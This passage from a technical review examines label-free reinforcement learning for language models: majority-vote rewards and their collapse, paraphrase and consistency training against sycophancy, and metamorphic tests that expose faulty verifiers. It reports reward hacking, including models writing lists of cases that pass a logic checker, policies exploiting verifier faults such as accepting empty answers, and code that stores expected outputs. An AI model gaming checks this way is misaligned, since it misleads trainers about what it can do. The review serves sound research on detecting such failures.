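Still, in the scattered example, training makes only a wrong answer more probable, and it discourages the three correct solutions along with the 24 stray ones. Any benefit has to come from some other effect of the training. For instance, the discouraged solutions may share careless habits, which would then become rarer on other questions too.

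There is some evidence that a model can improve even when the majority answers used to reward it are mostly wrong. Liao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with majority votes on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, went from 32.7% to 65.5% on MATH-500. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on about four-fifths of those questions, so the model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from the labels. It more likely learned to finish its solutions and state an answer in the right form. Other researchers have found that random rewards sometimes help Qwen models as much as rewards based on correct answers, so these models are a poor test of how much information the vote carries.

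The luck does not last, because training pulls the scattered solutions towards the majority, so $v$ grows and the share of correct rewards on that question goes to zero. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, attribute the limited results of TTRL to this rapid convergence. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the majority's share of the votes grew much faster than it did in training on the true answers. Accuracy levelled off once that share reached its ceiling, around step 125. It ended at 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for the model trained on the true answers. That second model was trained on the answers to the 30 questions it was scored on, so the gap probably overstates the difference in ability.

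Anyone who tracks only average reward accuracy will miss the problem. Shen and colleagues checked every reward while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH-500. About 94.7% of rewards were correct in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15, but by then 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong solutions, which entrench a wrong majority answer.

### Collapse to one answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on far more questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 questions per step, with 32 solutions per question, and tested it on three competitions that were not in the training data. With training sets of 12,000 and 919 problems, accuracy roughly doubled and came close to the best results from training with true answers.

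Their third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked between 400 and 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began roughly halfway through the first pass.

The reward rose abruptly just as accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with a few incoherent fragments followed by the answer 1. A constant answer satisfies every invariance relation, and the model had learned to give one. Training on the 12,000-problem set also collapsed when it went beyond two passes, and a different model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too.

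When the training set is small, the policy can stop changing before this happens. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the solutions to each question soon agreed and accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that the policy stops changing because a group of solutions in full agreement gives no training signal. On a large set, new questions keep arriving on which the solutions still disagree, and the policy can easily make them agree by giving one answer to everything. Most of the published gains from TTRL come from sets of 30 to 500 questions, which may be small enough for training to stop in this way.

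Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer doesn't work if the majorities are wrong from the start. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. The majority answer was almost never right, but agreement still climbed towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

Their wider comparison of five models on six benchmarks is useful because they report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its best point. On the four mathematics competitions, majority voting beat the untrained model in 18 of 20 cases, and the two failures were the only cases with a starting accuracy below 1%. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, one of graduate-level science and one of mathematics, it failed to beat the untrained model in five of ten cases. Starting accuracy does not explain these failures. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from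 53.6% to 46.0% on the mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. A model would score about 10.9% by always choosing the same letter out of ten, though Wang and colleagues do not say that this happened.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found fewer successes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, they trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science, using majority votes as rewards, and tested them on other problems. Only the models with extra mathematical pretraining improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single response. The Llama model did not improve here, although it had gained in the experiments of Liao and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. In those experiments it was trained on the questions it was tested on, which may explain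 most of the difference.

Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each problem through training for three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. Another 21.6% were solvable at first and got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The balance depends heavily on the model:

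| Model on MATH-500 | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The Llama model's average accuracy nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The table gives the number of problems but not the size of each change, so large gains on problems the model already solved fairly often may have outweighed many losses elsewhere.

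### Asking in other words

Agreement across wordings is a stricter test than agreement across samples. Suppose a policy answers the original wording of a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A vote on that wording will usually be wrong. If the policy answers a paraphrase correctly 70% of the time, a vote over equal numbers of answers to both versions favours the right answer, 55% to 45%. The paraphrase doesn't help if the policy misreads both versions in the same way, and such shared misreadings seem to have been common in Cho and colleagues' tests.

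Self-Harmony, a 2025 method that Shen and colleagues describe, has a model reformulate each question and picks the answer with consistent support in both versions. Bai and colleagues' TTVS goes further and trains on the new versions. It works as follows:

1. The policy answers the original question 32 times, and the majority answer becomes the label.
2. If the majority has between 12.5% and 87.5% of the votes, the policy writes several paraphrases that should have the same answer.
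3. In one kind of update, the policy votes on each version separately and learns from that version's own majority.
4. In the other kind, it pools answers to all the versions, takes one vote and rewards every answer that matches the joint winner.

The policy is given the majority answer when it paraphrases a question, so a wrong majority answer could influence the paraphrase. The filter discards only paraphrases that are too long and doesn't test whether the meaning has changed.

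On Qwen3-4B, the method beat plain voting even when plain voting used twice as many solutions per question:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.0% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Plain voting, 32 solutions | 85.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Plain voting, 64 solutions | 86.9% | 65.5% | 45.0% |
| Separate votes on each version only | 88.4% | 69.8% | 46.6% |
| Joint votes across versions only | 86.4% | 62.6% | 43.9% |
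| Full method, 32 solutions | 90.3% | 71.1% | 48.0% |

The fifth row is the one that tests the relation between wordings, and it is only about a point better than plain voting with 32 solutions. Separate votes, which don't compare the wordings, did better on every benchmark. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice on more varied questions, with little added by the metamorphic relation.

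These figures also don't show whether rephrasing works better for the same amount of compute. Bai and colleagues kept the number of solutions per update at 32 and found that memory use was nearly the same. But writing the paraphrases takes compute, and the paraphrases add updates, so the total amount of generated text can still differ.

Results were less favourable when Wang and colleagues compared plain voting with Co-Reward, another method that rewards agreement across alternative versions of a question. Both methods sampled 32 solutions and trained on eight. Co-Reward did worse than plain voting in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, better in two and the same in five. Neither method was their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour one, though either might have done better with different settings.

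Bai and colleagues trained for 10 passes over MATH-500 and the science questions, 20 over AMC and 40 over AIME 2024, and they report no runs longer than these. The sets are again small and fixed. Paraphrasing supplies a stream of new questions, and Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed under that condition. Paraphrasing also doesn't prevent a model from giving the same answer to every question. A long run on a large set would show whether the extra variety delays the collapse or hastens it.

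### Answering alike with and without a cue

Some additions to a prompt should not change the answer. "Is 91 prime?" and "I'm a mathematician and I'm sure 91 is prime, but please check" are the same question, but a sycophantic model, which tells users what they seem to want to hear, may answer them differently. A trainer can record the model's answer to the plain question and train the model to give the same answer when the user's claims are added.

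Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach, called consistency training, in 2025. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic and less willing to carry out harmful requests wrapped in misleading text. A variant that matched the model's internal activations instead of its answers reduced sycophancy equally well but was less effective against the harmful requests.

Consistency training has an advantage over voting because the trainer has a reason to trust one answer more than the other. The cue carries no information about the question and is known to mislead models, so the answer given without it is the better one to hold fixed.

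However, the training cannot make the policy more accurate than it already is on plain questions. If the policy is right 80% of the time on plain questions and 50% of the time when a flattering cue is added, fully successful training raises its accuracy with the cue to 80%. The remaining errors then appear both with and without the cue, so a tester can no longer find them by comparing the two answers.

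For the same reason, consistency training could harm a model that already behaves badly. A model might give dangerous advice when a user asks plainly but refuse when the prompt mentions a safety review. Training it towards its response to the plain prompt would make it consistent by removing the refusals, while training it towards its response to the other prompt would make it refuse in both cases. The metamorphic relation is the same either way and doesn't specify which response should be the target, so the trainer has to know that already.

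### Conditions under which agreement helped

Starting accuracy matters most, specifically the number of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. The average over a benchmark is a crude measure of this. Lin and colleagues found that their remedy, described below, worked best for models with starting accuracy between 30% and 70%. Weaker models have little correct behaviour to preserve, and stronger ones have few errors to fix.

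A trainer can also keep the labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every DAPO problem, stored the results and trained on those. The policy reached about the same accuracy as with continually updated votes, and training stayed stable. The stability makes sense because the policy can no longer make the labels worse, although wrong labels stay wrong. For example, answering 1 to every problem now earns a reward only where the original vote was 1.

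Stopping early works if the trainer has a few known answers. Accuracy on the different test sets peaked at nearly the same step, and holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, was enough to find it. The reward was still rising at that step, so it would have been misleading on its own.

Training on easier questions also helps, and choosing them needs no labels. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the untrained model agreed with itself most. Training on the whole set had collapsed within one pass, but three passes over this subset, which is the same amount of training, produced no collapse. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. The average reward settled at around 0.9, so the policy had little left to gain by agreeing with itself more. Shafayat and colleagues accept that a longer run might still collapse.

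Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work on a model where it had failed. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions before rewarding it for agreement. The model then improved on all the benchmarks they show. The same preparation did not work when they removed the reasoning from the solutions. The success still depended on labels at an earlier stage, because they had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers.

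### Overruling a wrong majority

A confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to identify the questions where the policy's most common answer is wrong without outside supervision. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, which reduces the harm from unlucky samples. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 cases, but it did not prevent the collapses on AIME 2025, where the votes were decisive and wrong.

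Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer differs from the one in the previous step. It rises early in training, while several answers compete, and drops when one answer takes over. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had dropped. Accuracy fell only later, so a drop in the flip rate gives some warning of the decline.

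Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the rewards on problems whose majority keeps changing and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on problems where one answer has become the clear majority after competing with others. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with plain voting to 29.2% for the Llama model, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. However, the flip rate drops whether the answer that takes over is correct or wrong, and it never rises much when a wrong answer dominates from the beginning.

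Tools can add evidence to the vote. Liao and colleagues have a language model turn each solution into a short Python program, run it and compare the result with the solution's answer. A solution that passes gets five votes instead of one. In Shen and colleagues' example, 18 solutions share the wrong majority answer and ten are correct. Suppose the check confirms five of the correct solutions and two of the wrong ones. The correct answer then gets 30 votes and the wrong one gets 26.

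This beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. With only 16 solutions per question, it still reached 20.0%, beating plain voting with 64 while using 60% fewer tokens, including those for the checks. The checker judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, so Liao and colleagues give its approval extra weight but don't discard everything that fails. When they let the policy run code while solving the problems and still rewarded it by majority vote, the results got worse.

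Their largest effect was on logic puzzles about two people who each always lie or always tell the truth. Plain voting lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while adding a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. The solver can work out the answer by itself if it receives a correct translation of the puzzle, so this comes close to training with an answer key. The Python check is also a kind of pseudo-oracle, and it can share the policy's errors if the program repeats the solution's mistaken approach.

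In TRUER, Shen and colleagues use labels from other questions to train a second model, the rectifier, to judge whether a solution is correct. They give extra weight to incorrect solutions in the majority and correct solutions in the minority. They then freeze the rectifier so that the policy's errors cannot spread to it during training. For each new question, the policy's solutions are grouped by answer, and the rectifier scores one from the largest group. If it rejects that solution, it scores one from the second-largest group. If it rejects both, no solution gets a reward.

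With this training, the share of wrong answers that the rectifier accepted on one fixed set of solutions fell from 52% to 18%. When Shen and colleagues applied both kinds of reward to the same 92,160 solutions from a MATH-500 run, the rectifier reduced the number of wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. Rewards for incorrect solutions fell by 73%, but more correct solutions went unrewarded.

Training with the rectifier gave higher accuracy than plain voting in all nine comparisons, by margins from under one point to several. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on AMC questions with a rectifier that had been trained only on MATH problems, and the share of correct rewards rose from 61% to 89%. Part of the benefit may come from the rectifier's size. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on AMC questions with a 4-billion-parameter rectifier, it gained 3.3 points over plain voting. With a rectifier of its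 own size, it gained 1.0 point, about an eighth of what true answers would have added.

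## Relations that expose shortcuts and faulty verifiers

A trainer can use metamorphic relations to find mistakes in an existing verifier, either by applying them as a second check on the policy's outputs or by testing the verifier directly. In both cases the trainer still relies mainly on the verifier to judge outputs, so the relations don't have to identify correct outputs by themselves.

### Telling a rule from a list

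Helff and colleagues studied tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and must write a general rule that explains them. Each task describes trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model writes its rule in a logic-programming language. The ordinary verifier applies the rule to these trains and checks that it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one.

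A test file by lukashelff, the account of the study's first author, contains a world small enough to work through by hand. Trains 0 and 2 each have a red car and go east, while trains 1 and 3 each have a blue car and go west.

| Answer | Ordinary check | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| Train 0 goes east, and train 2 goes east | Pass | Fail |
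| A train goes east if it has a blue car | Fail | Fail |

The middle answer is a list of cases. It labels all four trains correctly, so it passes the ordinary check just as a correct rule would. Helff and colleagues' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, renames every train and car, leaves the colours and other attributes unchanged, and applies the same answer again. If trains 0 to 3 become trains A to D, the rule about red cars correctly picks out A and C, but the list picks out nothing because it still uses the old names, 0 and 2.

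This check applies an invariance relation to the artefact and requires one extra run of a short logic program. It also raises no false alarms here, because a general rule about trains does not need to mention a particular train.

The test file includes a subtler shortcut, the rule that a train goes east if it does not go west. This rule passes the ordinary check because the program can look up the westbound labels. Those labels are unavailable in the renamed world, so the rule classifies every train as eastbound and fails.

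### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels, and counted the answers that passed the ordinary check but failed after renaming.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks: passed after renaming | Hardest 250 tasks: shortcuts | All 1,000 tasks: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
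| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 2% and 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes) | 2% to 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 chat | 0% to 14% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano wrote a shortcut 74% of the time. With the ordinary check alone, it would have appeared to solve about 77% of them, compared with 50% for GPT-5. Some of the lists were disguised. In one task, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions named individual cars, so renaming exposes it too.

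More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks, and GPT-5 mini wrote more of them when it had more time to reason. This suggests that models fall back on a list when they cannot find the rule.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiers, since none of the models trained without it wrote any. The evidence is mixed. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models, which certainly had such training, wrote no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, did write some.

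The group's larger comparison, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, covers 56 models and settings. Thirty of them wrote no shortcuts, and OpenAI's models wrote 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts found in the rest. Gemini 3 Flash passed the renaming check on 80.8% of tasks with no shortcuts, while GPT-5 passed on 81.8% with four. Reinforcement learning with a verifier therefore doesn't always lead models to write shortcuts. Whether it does may depend on whether the training tasks happened to reward lists.

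### Training with and without renaming

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the ordinary check and the other with rewards from the renaming check. They scored both copies on both checks throughout training, out of a maximum of 10 points.

With the ordinary check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

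The first run is good evidence that an ordinary verifier can teach a model to write lists, although it is only one run on one kind of task. The second result is less surprising, because a list earned nothing in that run and the policy had no reason to learn to write one. The gap counts only the shortcuts that renaming exposes, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the policy found the intended rules.

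According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the group has since accordingly made the renaming check its benchmark's standard validation program and kept the ordinary program available for detecting shortcuts.

### Wrong rules that ignore names

Suppose the two red cars in the small world are also the only long ones. The rule "a train goes east if it has a long car" then passes both checks, whether the intended rule was about length or colour. A policy could even list the eastbound trains without naming them, by describing each in full: a train goes east if it has one long red car with two wheels, or one short green car with three, and so on. This passes both checks as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions.

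To expose these answers, the verifier needs new trains with other combinations of attributes. The benchmark could supply them because each task includes the true rule, which can be used to label as many trains as needed. But that would be an ordinary test with known answers, which isn't possible when nobody knows the rule.

Moya and colleagues show why some outside information is necessary. They consider everything a training run records, including the prompts, responses, verdicts and policy parameters. If two accepted responses disagree, this record is the same whichever of them is correct, because the verdicts depend only on the verifier. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot be guaranteed to identify the wrong one, and a correction based only on the record cannot be guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted responses without also reducing correct ones. The renaming check adds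 information that the ordinary verifier lacks, but only about answers that depend on names. It does not help the trainer tell correct answers from wrong ones among those that pass both checks.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that renaming is also specific to this kind of task. In programming, the equivalent of a list is a program that stores the expected outputs of the visible tests. Renaming its variables would not change its behavior, but new inputs would expose it, and relations can be used to check the outputs.

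### Testing the answer checker

A verifier is a program, so a trainer can test it with relations too. A mathematics verifier, for example, has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. If it accepts an answer, it must also accept that answer rewritten in an equivalent form, and reject it if its value is changed. The trainer can test this without a question to which 1/2 is the answer.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers use the open-source library Math-Verify, one set up for LaTeX formulas and the other for plain expressions. The third cleans up the text of both answers and compares it. The fourth compares the answers as text, then as numbers, then with algebra software.

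| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers on which it returned a verdict | Accepted, when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Text, numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Most of the wrong rejections were unrelated to the mathematics. In the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of them. Math-Verify accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

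The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four figures cover somewhat different cases. Xin also generated 2,000 of the answers artificially. Without these, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the two best checkers swap places.

The figures also don't measure how many correct answers lose their reward in training, because policies don't produce all these rewritings equally often. Gupta and Joshi collect some rates from real outputs. On one set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In another audit, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

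Xin's change relation also exposed one kind of false pass. Three checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when it was smaller. Its overall rate of 16% does not show this pattern.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends testing verifiers this way before training. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for mathematics answers, calls to software tools and short programs, and compared each with a stricter version. The faulty verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of wrong outputs respectively, while the stricter ones accepted none. Because Ray chose the faults, these rates do not estimate how often verifiers in use accept wrong outputs.

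Ray's tests of existing software are more informative, though small. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those 10 are wrong by Ray's standard, which requires the output to mark its final answer clearly, but another user might reasonably accept them. A standard validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls because it could not parse any of them. Xin's second column guards against mistaking this kind of failure for accuracy, since a checker that crashes on every input also never accepts a wrong answer.

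Ray also simulated optimization against a faulty verifier. A simple search for highly rewarded answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97 with the faulty mathematics verifier, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the resulting answers. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and it accepted 76% of the answers.

### What planted errors do to training

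In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where the correct verdict is always known, and deliberately introduced different errors into the verifier.

Wrong rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as much as with a correct verifier. When it rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. A checker that rejects a final full stop would presumably teach the policy to leave it out. Under a fixed training budget, the delay can still lower accuracy. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy reached 51.8% with a checker's naturally occurring wrong rejections and 54.5% after the researchers corrected them.

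GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, so the policy can only learn to avoid a rejected format if its samples differ. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors tend to cluster in the same groups, though this may be partly because some prompts are harder than others.

False passes did more damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The policy only had to put "Certainly" before its normal reasoning, but to include "python" it started writing imitation code followed by an invented result, and it lost the ability to do the sums.

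Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain pattern $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that output $y$ would have under a correct verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

If $C(t)$ is negative, outputs with the pattern are worse than average. Rewarding such a pattern caused a collapse if the pattern was common at the start, but rare ones tended to disappear before they could do harm. Rewarding patterns with a positive $C(t)$ usually led to a plateau, even for some that were rare at first.

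The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy plateaued. When the researchers restricted the accepted errors to one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result of training was worse. A one-sided range seems to push the policy steadily towards answers that are too high or too low.

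Similar collapses happen with errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs in which a language model judged mathematics answers. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to exploit the judge's occasional acceptance of empty responses. A trainer could test for this fault before training with a change relation, since deleting the content of a correct answer must change the verdict.

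### False passes in ordinary code tests

Ordinary program tests often accept wrong code. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training and preregistered the main analysis.

The tasks were 250 short Python problems from the benchmark MBPP. One group of models was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each group. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 new problems using the larger kind of test set.

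The weak tests did little measurable harm. Models trained on the strong tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within the limit. However, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, so anyone who watched only the reward would have overestimated the policy.

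That upper bound is less reassuring because the total improvement was only about two points on the new problems. The experiment does not rule out that the weak tests reduced the policy's gain by a third.

About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set, and this share hardly changed during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 failing programs and judged 48% of them to be wrong. The rest mostly failed because of defects in the larger test set or disagreements about conventions. So roughly 7% of the rewards went to faulty programs. False passes didn't increase in 800-step runs with two of the models either, although for one of them a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

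The policy seems to have kept making mistakes it made before training. On 9 of the 11 problems Zhang compared, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely passing programs as among those of the trained models.

### Why lists spread and wrong programs did not

A list of cases works on every train task, so each time it earns a reward, the policy becomes more likely to use it on the others. Zhang's wrong programs shared no such method. On the problem with the largest persistent group of false passes, all 55 faulty programs differed, and none would have passed the tests for another problem.

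Writing a nearly correct program still exercises the skills a policy needs to write a correct one, whereas writing a list involves no search for a rule. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, nearly correct programs probably have a higher conditional advantage than lists. Lists were also most common on tasks that the models could rarely solve honestly, so honest attempts earned little competing reward.

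Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm from a false pass depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. Their evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were short. Helff and colleagues' policy had 7 billion parameters, and the gap appeared only after 250 steps. A more capable policy might find one method that passes weak tests on many problems, such as storing the expected outputs.

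A trainer can estimate the risk of false passes before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted well which problems would produce false passes in training (rank correlation 0.80), and the worst 18 problems accounted for about half of them. The audit needed a second set of tests with known outputs. Where none exists, a trainer could instead count the programs that pass the tests but violate a valid metamorphic relation. Each would be a proven false pass, so the count would be a lower bound on the true number.

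## Which relations exist for open-ended agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code, browsing the web or operating other software. Its tasks range from writing a simulation, where strong relations follow from physics, to writing an essay, where hardly any relations hold. The more someone knows about the right output before computing it, the more wrong outputs a relation can rule out.

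### Simulations and data analysis

Suppose an agent has to write a program that simulates how heat spreads along a metal rod with insulated ends. A trainer who doesn't know the right temperatures still knows three relations:

- Heat cannot leave the rod, so the total must be the same after 20 seconds as after 10. A program that loses a little heat at the ends violates this.
- Converting all the inputs from metres to centimetres must leave the temperatures unchanged. A program with a constant in metres buried in its code violates this.
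- Refining the grid must bring the temperatures closer to a limit at a known rate.

The last relation works as follows. The program divides the rod into cells of width $h$, and smaller cells give a more accurate result. With many standard methods, the error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, so the computed temperature at some point is about $f(h) = f^* + Ch^2$, where $f^*$ is the exact solution and $C$ is a constant. Halving the cells twice then gives

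$$\frac{f(h) - f(h/2)}{f(h/2) - f(h/4)} \approx \frac{\tfrac{3}{4}Ch^2}{\tfrac{3}{16}Ch^2} = 4.$$

A program that reports 50.16, 50.04 and 50.01 degrees passes, because the differences are 0.12 and 0.03, a ratio of 4. A program with a cruder formula at the ends of the rod may give a ratio near 2 instead. The check needs no label because the unknown correct temperature $f^*$ cancels out of the differences. For the same reason, the check cannot detect a program that converges at the right rate to the wrong temperature.

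All three relations miss the error in a program that simulates heat spreading twice as fast as it should. The program conserves heat, handles units correctly and converges properly, because its output would be correct for a different metal. Comparing that output with a single known solution would reveal the error.

Relations for data analysis are usually weaker. Suppose the agent writes a script that computes the average wage in a survey. Reordering or renaming the columns must not change the average, provided the verifier passes any new names to the script. Reordering catches a script that always reads the third column, but neither change catches a script that treats −99, the survey's code for a missing answer, as a wage. With wages of 20 and 30 dollars and one missing answer, that script reports $(20 + 30 - 99)/3 = -16.33$ for any order of the columns.

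A change relation does catch it. Converting the wages to cents, while leaving the missing-answer code alone, must multiply the average by 100. The faulty script now reports $(2000 + 3000 - 99)/3 = 1633.67$. To apply this relation correctly, the trainer has to know that −99 is a code. Relations of this kind also can't settle whether to include part-time workers or how to treat extreme values. Choices like these led 29 analyses of one dataset to different conclusions.

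### An easier problem must not get a worse result

Suppose an agent is asked for the cheapest trip that arrives by 6 p.m. and returns one for $300. It is then asked for the cheapest trip that arrives by 8 p.m. and returns one for $340. The second answer is wrong because the $300 trip also meets the later deadline. Checking that a later deadline never raises the price detects this error, but not the error of an agent that answers $340 both times when a $250 trip exists.

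Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, used this rule to test policies that control vehicles and robots in simulated games. A crash does not prove that the policy made a mistake, since some crashes are unavoidable. But suppose state $t$ is a relaxation of state $s$, meaning that it is at least as easy, for example the same road with one car removed. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the policy fails from $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If the policy fails more often from the easier state, then

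$$P(t) > P(s) \geq P^*(s) \geq P^*(t),$$

so some other policy would do better from $t$.

Eniser and colleagues made states easier by removing a car in a driving game, lowering the ground under a lunar lander and smoothing the terrain for a walking robot. The driving game was simple enough that they could find every state from which the policy could have done better, 589 on average. Testing with the relation found 553 of them. In the lander game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a fault would have been badly misleading.

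A policy that crashes from every state satisfies the relation. This matters less here than in most tasks because the simulator reports crashes and the trainer can penalize them directly. The relation helps identify states where the policy could have avoided failure, and Eniser and colleagues suggest returning those states to training.

They wrote their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derived them automatically from formal descriptions of planning problems, along with a bound on how much less the best plan must cost from one state than from another. If the best plan from $t$ costs at least 3 less than the best plan from $s$, and the policy's plans cost 10 from $s$ and 8 from $t$, then the policy's plan from $t$ costs at least 1 more than the best one. A rule that only forbade worse results on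 easier problems would have missed this, because 8 is less than 10. These tests found faults much faster than methods that search for better plans, and combining the two worked best in almost all cases. But most agent tasks have no formal description, so someone would have to write the relaxations.

### Chess, legal judgments and forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) first made the case for testing models this way when people cannot check their answers. Its clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No person can say whether 0.3 is the right rating for a difficult position, but if White and Black swap positions, the rating for the player to move must stay the same.

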